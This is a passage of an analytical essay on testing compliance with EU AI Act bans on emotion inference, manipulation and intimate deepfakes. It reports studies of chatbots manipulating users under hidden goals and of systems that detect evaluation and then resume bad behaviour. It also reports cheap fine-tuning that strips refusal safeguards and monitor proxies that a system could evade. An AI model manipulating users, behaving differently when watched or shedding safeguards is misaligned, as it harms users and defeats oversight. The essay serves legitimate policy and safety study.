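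This result still wouldn't show that the system recognises anger. The system might react to volume alone, which the tester can check by playing the calm recording more loudly. It might also mishear shouted words, which the tester can check by giving it only its own transcripts of both recordings. If the transcripts alone lead to the same difference, transcription errors probably explain it.

If a test finds no difference in any of 1,000 independent pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs would differ. At that rate, tone could still change the outcome of up to about 300 in 100,000 calls. The result also applies only to the tones, languages and outputs tested. Actors' anger is usually more obvious than the resentment of someone who wants to keep their job, and a model may react to one but not the other.

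Effects can also cancel out across groups. If an angry voice made a follow-up more likely for women and less likely for men, the totals could show no difference, so the tester should report results by group. A null result also doesn't show whether the system calculates emotion scores without using them, or how later versions of the model will behave.

Even with these limits, the test has a stated rule, observable evidence, a decision procedure and an error rate. An outsider can run it without access to the model's internals or any real employee's voice.

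### Controls and what each one loses

The strongest control is to transcribe speech and give the model only the text. If two recordings produce the same transcript, the model receives the same input and its outputs have the same probabilities, so non-interference holds by construction. A tester only has to compare transcripts, which is a syntactic check. The provider must also keep tone out of the text, because some transcription software adds exclamation marks or notes such as "[shouting]".

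With only a transcript, the assistant misses sarcasm, hesitation and much of the difference between a question and a statement. It can't coach someone on pronunciation or detect that a caller is whispering because someone dangerous is in the room. Transcription also doesn't stop the model from inferring emotions from words. Under the Commission's reading, such inference is outside the ban, although its example is software that analyses the tone of a written article. A court might take a different view of a transcript that exists only because an employer recorded someone's voice.

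A provider could instead leave the audio alone and disable emotion outputs by removing the emotion field and training the model not to describe feelings in free text. The assistant could still understand tone, but autistic users would lose a lawful function, and so would call centres that want to calm angry customers. The check on free text depends on a labeller, and the call ranking in the earlier example would continue because it never named an emotion.

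With access tiers, the provider could keep emotion analysis but offer it only to customers it has verified, such as makers of medical devices. An auditor can easily check the list of approved accounts. Verification takes time and money, which would probably put private users and small companies at a disadvantage. Approving a customer also doesn't control how it uses the function. A hospital approved for a legitimate medical purpose could still use it on its thousands of staff.

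Declarations follow the wording of the ban more closely. Before switching on emotion analysis, a deployer could have to state whose voices it will process, in what setting, and under which exception, if any. Software can then block every combination that the Act forbids. This burdens honest deployers very little, but dishonest ones can lie and careless ones will choose whatever answer lets them continue. The declaration still has some value against a liar, because an employer that has signed "customers only" can't later claim it misunderstood what the function was for.

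The provider can also log each use of emotion analysis with the declaration that covered it. An auditor could then look for contradictions, such as an account that declared "customers only" but submitted recordings from the staff channel. The logs don't reveal undeclared purposes, and they create a privacy problem if they contain the emotion labels. It is usually enough to record that an analysis took place, on which channel and under which declaration.

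For a general-purpose voice assistant, I would combine these controls. Workplace accounts should use transcription by default. Direct audio should be available where the deployer needs it and the provider has run the paired test on the outputs that reach managers. Emotion analysis should be a separate function that requires a declaration.

### When the provider doesn't know the setting

Testing the product can't give a provider the information it lacks about its customers. For *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the facial emotion recogniser from an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. They improved the model until it met the reliability and fairness criteria of an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The model could pass all of those tests and still be illegal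 if an employer used it to infer employees' emotions. Better accuracy wouldn't make that use legal, because the ban has no exception for accurate systems.

The provider could learn more by watching its customers, but the Commission doesn't specify where it draws the line between acceptable checks for misuse and the general monitoring it rules out. Reading every conversation to find employers who discuss their workers' moods would probably cross that line. Checking the declaration whenever someone calls the emotion function probably wouldn't, since the provider would check only customers who use that function, and would see their settings rather than their conversations.

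This is another reason to make emotion analysis a separate tool. When the ability is spread throughout a model that handles audio directly, the provider has to examine everything to look for misuse. If emotion analysis requires a specific tool call, the monitor can watch for that call, and a shield can refuse it before it runs.

A provider can detect some signs of misuse without reading content. An account that declares personal use but connects 400 telephone lines is unlikely to belong to a private individual. The provider could ask the customer to confirm the declaration, and suspend the emotion function if the customer doesn't answer. This check would miss an employer with six staff, so the provider also needs a way for employees to report misuse. Employees are often the only people who know that the tool is being used at work.

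### Enforcement so far

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, considered a borderline case in *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026*. Myndoor sells a plug-in for Slack and Teams that estimates workers' stress from the messages they write. Employers buy it, but each worker chooses whether to switch it on and receives the results privately. Employers could request a weekly report on the overall stress level.

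Myndoor had built several controls into that report. The system produced it only if at least ten workers were active. The report covered the whole workforce rather than single departments, and employers could view the result but not download data. Only one company had ever received a report, and the regulator found no evidence that anyone could be identified from it. The regulator therefore found no violation and imposed no fine.

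But it formally warned Myndoor that future reports were likely to break the law, because it couldn't rule out that some employers would work out whose scores were in the averages. A threshold of ten is weak protection. Suppose the average stress score of eleven workers is 5.0, and it drops to 4.6 after one of them switches the plug-in off. If nobody else's score has changed, that worker's score was 11 × 5.0 − 10 × 4.6 = 9. The regulator told Myndoor to prevent employers from learning anything, even indirectly, about the workers who use the plug-in.

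PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) describes the decision as one of the first in Europe to invoke both the GDPR and the AI Act. It also reports that the warning covers likely violations of the AI Act, but the formal warning cites only data protection and labour rules, and Article 5(1)(f) appears only in the reasoning. The regulator still used the emotion ban to support its view of a tool that reads text, without discussing whether chat messages are biometric data. They are not on the Commission's reading, but providers shouldn't assume that every authority will treat text as outside the ban.

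Inspections have also begun in Denmark, where Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the agency had completed its first checks on forbidden AI practices. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the agency supervises five of the bans, including the one on inferring emotions, so these checks may not have covered emotion inference.

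### Should the source of the data matter?

Limiting the ban to biometric data is odd, as Myndoor's plug-in illustrates. A manager will probably treat a stress score the same way whether software calculated it from a voice or from chat messages.

Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, proposes that regulation should start from the conclusion drawn about a person, regardless of the data used to reach it. In his main example, an employer receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version the score comes from a device that measures brain signals, and in the other it comes from the applicant's writing and old posts. The accuracy, the recipient and the hiring decision are the same in both versions, but different laws may apply.

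His rule would cover a system if three things are true:

- technology produces or substantially shapes a representation, such as a score, label, ranking or profile
- someone presents or uses it as evidence about how a person thinks, feels, intends or decides
- it is linked, or could reasonably be linked, to an identifiable person.

Renaming the score "engagement" or "risk" wouldn't avoid the rule if people used it as evidence of a mental state. The rule would then apply even if the score were inaccurate. Horiuchi avoids the term "mental data" because it makes unreliable guesses sound like facts about someone's mind. He cites a study in which language models estimated personality traits from Facebook posts. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own answers, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation between people.

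Most of the practices covered would stay legal but carry one of three levels of duties, depending on factors such as how intrusive the method is and how much the decision matters. Horiuchi would presume only the worst combinations illegal, such as covert inference that feeds into manipulation or major decisions. He presents the scheme as a way to classify cases and has not tested it in practice.

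The best argument for the narrower rule is that it is clear to administer, an advantage Horiuchi concedes to laws that protect only neural data. Regulators and companies can recognise a brain scanner or a voice recording. A rule that covers text would reach a huge amount of ordinary software, including any assistant that summarises an email as "Dana is frustrated about the deadline". People also have less control over their voices and faces than over their words, so they are less able to keep their feelings from a system that analyses voices or faces.

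The narrower rule is not always easier to check, though. Suppose the voice assistant writes that employee 17 "may not be happy in the role". Under the Commission's reading, the sentence is a problem if the model relied on the employee's voice, but not if it relied only on the words. To tell which, a tester needs the paired recordings. Under Horiuchi's source-neutral rule, the sentence is a problem either way, so a labeller can simply look for it. Horiuchi's rule therefore needs more semantic judgement overall but less investigation of what went on inside the model.

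Some legislators have gone beyond biometric data. California's Assembly Bill 1883, which the legislature passed in August 2026, would forbid employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states. According to Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, the bill's definition of such tools includes those that collect communications, so a plug-in like Myndoor's could fall under it. The only exemption Santiago describes is for defence, space and similar federal work. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, would have allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool did not use AI to infer emotions. The penalty would be low, at up to $500 per violation, and the governor had not signed the bill by 2 October 2026.

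The EU's directive on platform work forbids companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2026. This ban also applies whatever the source of the data, so a delivery platform can't rely on the Commission's exclusion for text.

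### Laws that require emotion detection

Other laws push providers towards inferring emotions. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The rules would require providers to be able to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if a user shows extreme emotions. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts.

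These duties rarely conflict with Article 5 directly, because most people talk to companion chatbots outside work and education. But a provider that sells one model everywhere can't comply with all these laws by removing the model's ability to recognise distress. If a university requires its students to use a voice chatbot that screens them for depression, the Commission considers the screening illegal even if it is meant to help them. Detecting an immediate risk of suicide might still be lawful, since the safety exception covers life and health. A provider would have to switch off one kind of distress detection and keep another, depending on whether the student or the university had set up the account.

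## Can a ban on manipulation be checked?

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act depends much more on the effect on the user than the ban on emotion inference does. An employer can break the ban on emotion inference without influencing or hurting anyone. Many manipulative techniques are visible in a transcript, but estimating their effect requires trials that compare groups of people. The largest trial described below suggests that the number of manipulative messages a model sends is a poor guide to how many people it influences.

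### The elements of the ban

Someone must supply or use an AI system for the ban to apply. The European Commission lists three further conditions, which must all hold, with a plausible causal link between them:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. (A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, like an image that flashes by too quickly to notice.)
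- The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A tester who has only the transcript can examine part of each element:

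| Element | What a transcript can show | What else a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Guilt trips, threats, contradictions | Facts outside the conversation, such as whether an offer really ends tonight |
| Objective | Repeated steering towards one outcome | The system's instructions and training rewards |
| Impaired informed decision | Missing or misleading information | What the user already knew and understood |
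| Changed decision | What the user planned before and after | What the user would have done without the technique |
| Significant harm | A large purchase, talk of self-harm | The user's health and finances, sometimes months later |

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers approve of them. But the Commission doesn't count incidental manipulative behaviour as "purposefully manipulative" if the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Safeguards can therefore affect whether the company breached the ban, as well as show how well it tried to prevent a breach.

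The Commission also makes a changed decision easier to prove than the wording of the Act suggests. An authority can show that the technique was likely to change the decision of an average member of the targeted group, without showing that a particular user decided differently. This test comes from consumer law, and a company can check for the effect by running a trial with people from that group. But an average is less informative for a chatbot that adapts to each user, so authorities may also examine how such a system affected specific individuals.

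"Significant harm" has no numerical threshold. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Bruises normally fall below the threshold, and serious injuries above it. A user who sleeps badly for three months is a much more debatable case.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. In the Commission's account, a persuader is open about their aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves the other person able to weigh it. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A manipulator mostly works covertly, often exploits biases or weaknesses, and often benefits at the other person's expense.

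A company may analyse customers' emotions to improve its support if the customers know about it. If it secretly uses the same analysis to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy, it is manipulating them. The emotion labels could be identical in both cases, so a tester would need to know what the company told its customers and how it set its prices.

Checking only for covert techniques isn't enough, though. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so such a check could miss one that a company had openly disclosed. It would also wrongly flag a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. In another of the Commission's examples, that chatbot is outside the ban because temporary discomfort is not significant harm.

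### Hidden influence and trickery

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their definitions would lead a tester to look for different evidence. Two cases show the differences. In the first, a health chatbot describes accurately and vividly how lung disease kills, which frightens a smoker into quitting. In the second, a companion chatbot flatters a lonely user whenever the conversation seems about to end, and the user keeps talking until two in the morning.

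*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing another person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own choice. Deception is a special case, in which the manipulator plants a false belief.

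On this view, the health warning isn't manipulation, because the smoker can see that the chatbot is trying to frighten them. But if the chatbot had worked out that recently bereaved people are easy to scare, and had sent the same warning a week after the smoker's father died, it would have covertly exploited a weakness. A labeller that read only the message could not tell the two cases apart.

The flattery is manipulation if the user doesn't realise that the compliments serve to prolong the conversation. If the user realises this and stays anyway, the influence is harder to call hidden. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar problem with open guilt trips. They suspect that the manipulator usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, and they argue that people can take an influence into account once they recognise it. That argument is plausible for a customer who sees through a salesman's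 tricks, but less convincing for someone who knows exactly why they can't put their phone down.

A different objection to their argument, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, is that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so showing that technology reduces autonomy requires empirical evidence. This fits Article 5(1)(a), where proving that a manipulative technique was used does not prove that it impaired anyone's decision-making.

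The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his account, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. One such norm might be that people should fear things in proportion to the danger. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, so open guilt trips can count as manipulation.

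The health warning passes this test if the chatbot aims to make the smoker as afraid as the risk justifies, but fails if it aims to make them more afraid than that, even if every sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists drawing attention to something a person fears, and heightening that fear, among tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. The flattery is manipulative if its aim is to make the user feel guilty about going to bed or believe that the chatbot will miss them.

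*Interpersonal Manipulation* ultimately rejects the trickery account. The phrase "what the manipulator thinks" is hard to apply to chatbots, because a system that learned by trial and error that compliments prolong conversations may represent nothing about how a lonely person ought to feel. A tester could use an outside standard instead, but would then have to decide how much fear of lung disease is appropriate.

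### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look specifically at systems that manipulate people although their designers never meant them to. They don't propose a single definition. They describe four aspects that a definition might include, and how someone could measure each:

- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way earns the system more reward in training.
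- **Intent:** the system acts as though it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, so the behaviour is systematic and not an accident.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- **Harm:** the person is worse off than they would have been otherwise.

An incentive to manipulate is probably the easiest thing for a provider to check, because the provider chose the training rewards. If a companion chatbot earns reward for every extra minute of conversation, it has an incentive to flatter people who are about to leave. But a system may never act on an incentive, and it may manipulate without one, by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

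Covertness is harder to measure. A researcher can ask users whether they noticed an attempt to influence them, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

To measure harm, the researcher has to choose a baseline. Without the chatbot, the lonely user might have phoned a friend, or might have sat alone and felt worse. With a less flattering chatbot, they might have gone to bed at eleven. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing a baseline involves value judgements. Using the person's earlier state doesn't solve this, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them.

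*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes using incentives, intent and covertness to identify "purposefully manipulative" techniques under the Act. It treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires.

| Account | True but frightening warning | Flattery of a lonely user |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation, unless the chatbot covertly exploits a weakness | Manipulation if the user doesn't see the purpose |
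| Trickery | Not manipulation if the intended fear fits the danger | Manipulation if the aim is a false belief or unjustified guilt |
| The four aspects | Open and beneficial, even if the system has an incentive to frighten people | A clear incentive if long sessions earn reward; covertness and harm depend on the user |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Outside the ban, because quitting isn't a significant harm | Inside the ban only if significant harm is reasonably likely |

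True statements can still be manipulative under all of these accounts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by talking about recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but the friend gets a false impression of the risk.

According to the Commission, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour may fall under the ban on manipulation. An app that uses a human-like personality to keep users engaged does not, as long as it avoids other manipulative practices that are likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Conversations with the two apps might look the same during the first week. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under the separate ban on exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. But exploiting loneliness may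 still break the ban on manipulation.

A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is unlikely to prevent this kind of gradual harm, even though it covers harms that accumulate. To detect it, a provider would have to keep and compare months of intimate conversations, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

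### Intent and deception in causal models

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in terms of causes and choices, although words like "intent" and "purposefully" seem to require access to a system's mind. Suppose an agent chose action A over action B, and an outcome followed. Roughly, the agent intended that outcome if B would have been just as good for the agent had B been certain to cause the same outcome.

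In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. The full definition also handles actions that an agent takes for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

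The same test applies to flattery. Suppose a companion chatbot earns one point per minute of conversation, and flattery leads to another 40 minutes while a plain goodbye leads to one. If a plain goodbye were also certain to lead to 40 minutes, it would score just as well. The chatbot therefore flattered the user to prolong the conversation.

A tester can also ask whether the system intended the user to believe that it would miss them. If that belief keeps the user talking, a plain goodbye would work just as well if the user were guaranteed to hold the belief anyway, so the system intended the belief. If the user stays because compliments are pleasant, the belief was only a side effect. The answer depends on why flattery works on this user, which may not be clear from the transcript.

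Intent alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because a health chatbot rewarded when people quit smoking also intends to influence them. A definition of deception adds conditions about belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a small war game. One player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The opponent sees only whether this player defends or retreats, and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for acting according to its type, which means retreating if it is weak.

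If the player always defends, the opponent does best to attack only after a retreat. A weak player then has these options:

| Weak player's action | Opponent's response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | No attack | 2 |
| Retreat | Attack | 1 |
| Retreat, if no attack were certain | No attack | 3 |

The weak player defends, and this meets all three conditions for deception:

- The player intentionally causes the opponent's decision. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would prefer to retreat, so it defends in order to prevent an attack.
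- The opponent falsely believes that the player is strong. It acts as it would if it had seen a strong player, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one.
- The player doesn't believe that it is strong.

All three conditions refer to behaviour, so a program can check them without deciding whether the player has a mind. Sahbane and colleagues built a shield that checks them during training and rejects deceptive strategies. With the shield, the system learned the best honest strategy in two toy games. For comparison, they tested a method that stops the system from learning to influence the other player at all. This method also prevented deception, but the system learned nothing in a game where it could succeed only by giving the other player useful information.

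These games are much simpler than conversations with a chatbot. Each has a single round, the other player's strategy is fixed, and the program checks every possible situation. Nobody can list every situation that might arise in a conversation with a lonely person. Many compliments are also neither clearly true nor clearly false, so it is unclear what false belief "you're fascinating" would create.

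Testing intent on a finished model is difficult too. Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test matches their definition of intent if an agent always adapts optimally when its circumstances change. But a chatbot that learned to flatter people may keep doing so when sessions have a fixed length and flattery can no longer prolong them. The test would then wrongly indicate that the chatbot never used flattery to prolong conversations.

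### How often models try, and how often they succeed

A model's propensity to manipulate is how often it uses manipulative techniques, and its efficacy is how often those techniques change people's beliefs or behaviour. Benchmarks made of prompts measure only propensity. DarkBench, for example, tests models for manipulative patterns such as sycophancy and trying to retain users. It can show that a model tries to keep people talking, but not whether it succeeds, because the test involves no real users.

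Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then either read information cards that favoured one side or discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't mention these tactics and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

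A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of responses from the other version.

This large difference in propensity often made little difference to efficacy. The following shares come from the study's counts and cover participants who initially leaned against the side being promoted:

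| Subject | Switched after reading cards | Switched after talking to the AI without manipulative instructions | Switched after talking to the AI with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The difference between the two AI versions was statistically significant only for health. The AI had little effect on some other measures. For example, about 15% of participants in both AI groups gave up part of their bonus for a political cause, compared with 12% of those who read the cards.

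Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when participants were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct the results for the number of comparisons.

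The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The model that labelled them was right in 94.8% of clear cases but only 57.3% of hard ones. When experts reviewed a small sample of hard cases, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.15 with the model and slightly below zero with ordinary reviewers. The share of responses with a manipulative tactic was also higher when simulated users replaced real ones, rising to 64.5% with manipulative instructions and 22.3% without.

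### What a trial can prove about a changed decision

A trial can't identify which participants the AI caused to switch, because nobody sees the same person both read the cards and talk to the AI. It can still put limits on their number. If a share p of people switch after talking to the AI and a share q switch after reading the cards, then

p − q ≤ share who would switch only with the AI ≤ the smaller of p and 1 − q

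(If p is less than q, the lower limit is zero.) For the finance task without manipulative instructions, p is 62% and q is 35%. So at least 27% of these participants would have switched with the AI but not with the cards, and the true share could be as high as 62%. For health, p is 41% and q is 46%, so the lower limit is zero, but the upper limit is still 41%. The AI might have changed many people's decisions in one direction while the cards changed slightly more in the same direction. A trial that finds no average effect therefore doesn't show that a chatbot changed nobody's decision. (These limits ignore sampling error.)

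The trial alone also can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A participant may have switched funds because the AI explained the risks better than a card could. A trial that matched Article 5 more closely would compare a chatbot that uses the suspected technique with one that gives the same information without it, and then test what participants understood.

Significant harm is the hardest element to test, since researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues used fictional funds and supplements, and participants risked only small bonuses. Their results for India also differed from those for the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a provider can't assume that one trial covers all its users.

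*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites research by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice chats, at least in the short term. Krook describes several real cases, including one in which a chatbot encouraged a Belgian man to kill himself and another in which Bing's chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife. Such cases show that chatbots can push people towards serious harm, but not how often this happens or what each person would have done without the chatbot.

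### The code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, treats manipulation as a risk for providers to manage. Under its safety and security chapter, providers of the most advanced models agree to assess four particular risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and cyberattacks. On manipulation, the code focuses on models that could strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

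Akbulut and colleagues note that the code and Article 5 both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also measure manipulative conduct, because testers can observe it reliably at that stage and because it wrongs people even when it fails.

An auditor can check whether a provider made the assessment the code requires, which tests it ran and what it did about the results. But a model that is no better than existing tools at swaying an electorate could still keep a lonely user awake every night, so passing the assessment is weak evidence that a companion app built on the model complies with Article 5.

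Tests before release can also miss a system that recognises when it is under evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission's guidelines give this as an example of a deceptive technique.

### Proxies that a monitor can check

A provider can't monitor manipulation directly, but it can monitor particular acts that often accompany it:

| Proxy | What software can check | How a system could comply and still manipulate |
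|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed sponsorship | A disclosure comes before each sponsored recommendation | Disclose the payment, then exploit the customer's anxiety to sell the product |
| False claims of scarcity | Each claim matches the stock database | Release two rooms at a time, so that "only two left" is always true |
| Claims to be human | No message claims that the chatbot is a person | Admit to being an AI, then say it will be lonely without the user |
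| Obstruction when a user tries to leave | After a goodbye, the system sends one short farewell and stops | Flatter users before they think of leaving |

Once a labeller has recognised the recommendations and disclosures, the three-state monitor described earlier is enough to check the sponsorship rule. For scarcity claims, the provider can use a tool like the one that automatically added the shopping assistant's disclosures. It inserts the number of available rooms from the hotel's database, and a filter blocks any other statement about availability. The hotel still controls the database, so this doesn't guarantee that the number is accurate.

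A chatbot's claims to be human are usually explicit, so a labeller should detect most of them. The labeller needs an exception for fiction, or it will stop users from writing plays with the chatbot. Preventing these claims doesn't prevent attachment. Krook cites a study in which some users thought they were talking to a person even though the system had identified itself as a chatbot, and evidence that labels can increase trust in a system.

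The rule on leaving can have a deadline, like the earlier rule that an agent must stop within one turn, but it takes effect only when someone says goodbye. A chatbot that ends every evening with "remind me tomorrow, there's something I've been wanting to tell you" would comply if that counted as one short farewell. The provider could prevent this with a fixed farewell message, but the chatbot could still say the same thing ten minutes before the goodbye.

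The proxies also catch conduct that Article 5 allows. A shop that falsely claims to have only two pairs of socks left deceives customers but is unlikely to cause significant harm. It may still break EU consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm, or the Digital Services Act, which bans online platforms from using dark patterns (interfaces that mislead or pressure users). A check for false scarcity therefore fits those laws better than it fits the ban on manipulation.

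### Can proxies still reduce harm?

Proxies can prevent some manipulation without defining it, which is the best argument for them. A chatbot that can't invent shortages, hide payments, pretend to be human or pester people who are leaving has fewer ways to exploit anyone. These rules also protect people whom a chatbot deceives without causing them significant harm, and an auditor can test them without settling the philosophical dispute over what manipulation is.

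The DeepMind trial is a reason for caution about how much harm these controls prevent. Removing the manipulative instructions greatly reduced the share of policy responses with manipulative tactics, but almost as many participants switched sides as with the instructions. That doesn't refute the argument, since the trial's eight tactics were mostly different from these four proxies and switching sides isn't necessarily harmful. But a provider shouldn't report a fall in flagged messages as an equal fall in manipulation. To measure the effect on users, it could randomly assign them to versions with and without a control, and compare outcomes such as cancelled purchases or time spent talking after midnight.

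Proxies can also push a system towards tactics that nobody is checking for. If training rewards long conversations and penalises only obstruction after a goodbye, it will favour whatever else keeps people talking. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a recommender that earns a point whenever the user watches something can score perfectly either by matching the user's tastes or by showing addictive content.

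A provider should therefore change the reward as well as monitor the messages. An auditor can check whether session length is among the training rewards, which is much easier than deciding whether a compliment was manipulative. The auditor also needs to examine how the company chooses between product versions, because Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and adjustment can select for manipulative strategies that raise profits, even if no single round of training optimises for them.

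They also suggest asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on a service, and asking later whether they approve of how it has changed them. A companion app could do this every month. If many users say they want to spend half an hour a day but spend three hours, the provider has a reason to investigate, and it can learn this without reading any conversations. The gap wouldn't prove manipulation, because some people will have enjoyed the app more than they expected. A chatbot could also persuade users to give a higher figure, so the app should ask on a separate screen that the chatbot can't influence.

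## What counts as enough evidence that a safeguard works?

The bans on manipulation and emotion inference describe a forbidden practice and leave providers to work out the safeguards. EU legislators made safeguards part of two newer bans, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Supplying an image generator can now be illegal because its safeguards are too weak, even if nobody built it to undress people. Providers and authorities therefore need to know how much testing is enough.

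### A ban that depends on safeguards

Apps that turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude had been spreading for years, as Koever (2026) recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. But the scandal that drew the most attention involved Grok, the general-purpose chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress real people in photos, including children. According to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

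A ban on apps made for undressing people would not have covered Grok. In Article 5(1a), the European Parliament and Council therefore forbid supplying a system in either of two cases:

- Its intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

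Suppose a company sells a photo editor that changes pictures on request. The editor has many lawful uses, so only the second case matters. After Grok, the company could hardly argue that requests to undress people were unforeseeable. "Reproducible" probably excludes a one-off result. A tester who finds a request that works can repeat it 100 times and count the successes, but the legislators didn't specify how many successes are enough.

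"Significant technical modification" is vague too. Rewording a request clearly isn't one, but retraining a downloaded model might be. Retraining can be very cheap. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. According to Koever, anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result as a new system.

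Deployers have a much narrower duty. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the forbidden material. An advertising agency can lawfully make shoe adverts with a badly protected generator, even if it accidentally produces a nude, but the agency would break the ban if it got around a generator's strong safeguards to undress a celebrity in an image. Private users aren't deployers, so this ban doesn't cover a teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo, though criminal law may apply.

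Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the Digital Omnibus, explains "reasonable and adequate". Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. Because adequacy requires both, a provider can't justify an ineffective filter by showing that its competitors' filters are equally ineffective.

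Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate, but neither the article nor the recital does so, so a provider whose filter fails once in 1,000 attempts can't tell whether that is adequate. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the two bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### What a tester can see in an image

A reviewer can usually see whether a picture is realistic and shows intimate parts. The picture alone doesn't establish whether it shows an identifiable person who consented. For example, the photo editor can't determine whether a portrait shows the customer or the customer's former partner.

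The provider can avoid both questions by making the editor refuse to add nudity to any photo of a person. This rule blocks some lawful uses, such as medical images and pictures of consenting adults, but is much easier to test. Testers can use photos of adult volunteers. The editor receives no information about their consent, so its refusals are good evidence of how it handles photos of other people, provided the volunteers vary enough in age, sex and appearance.

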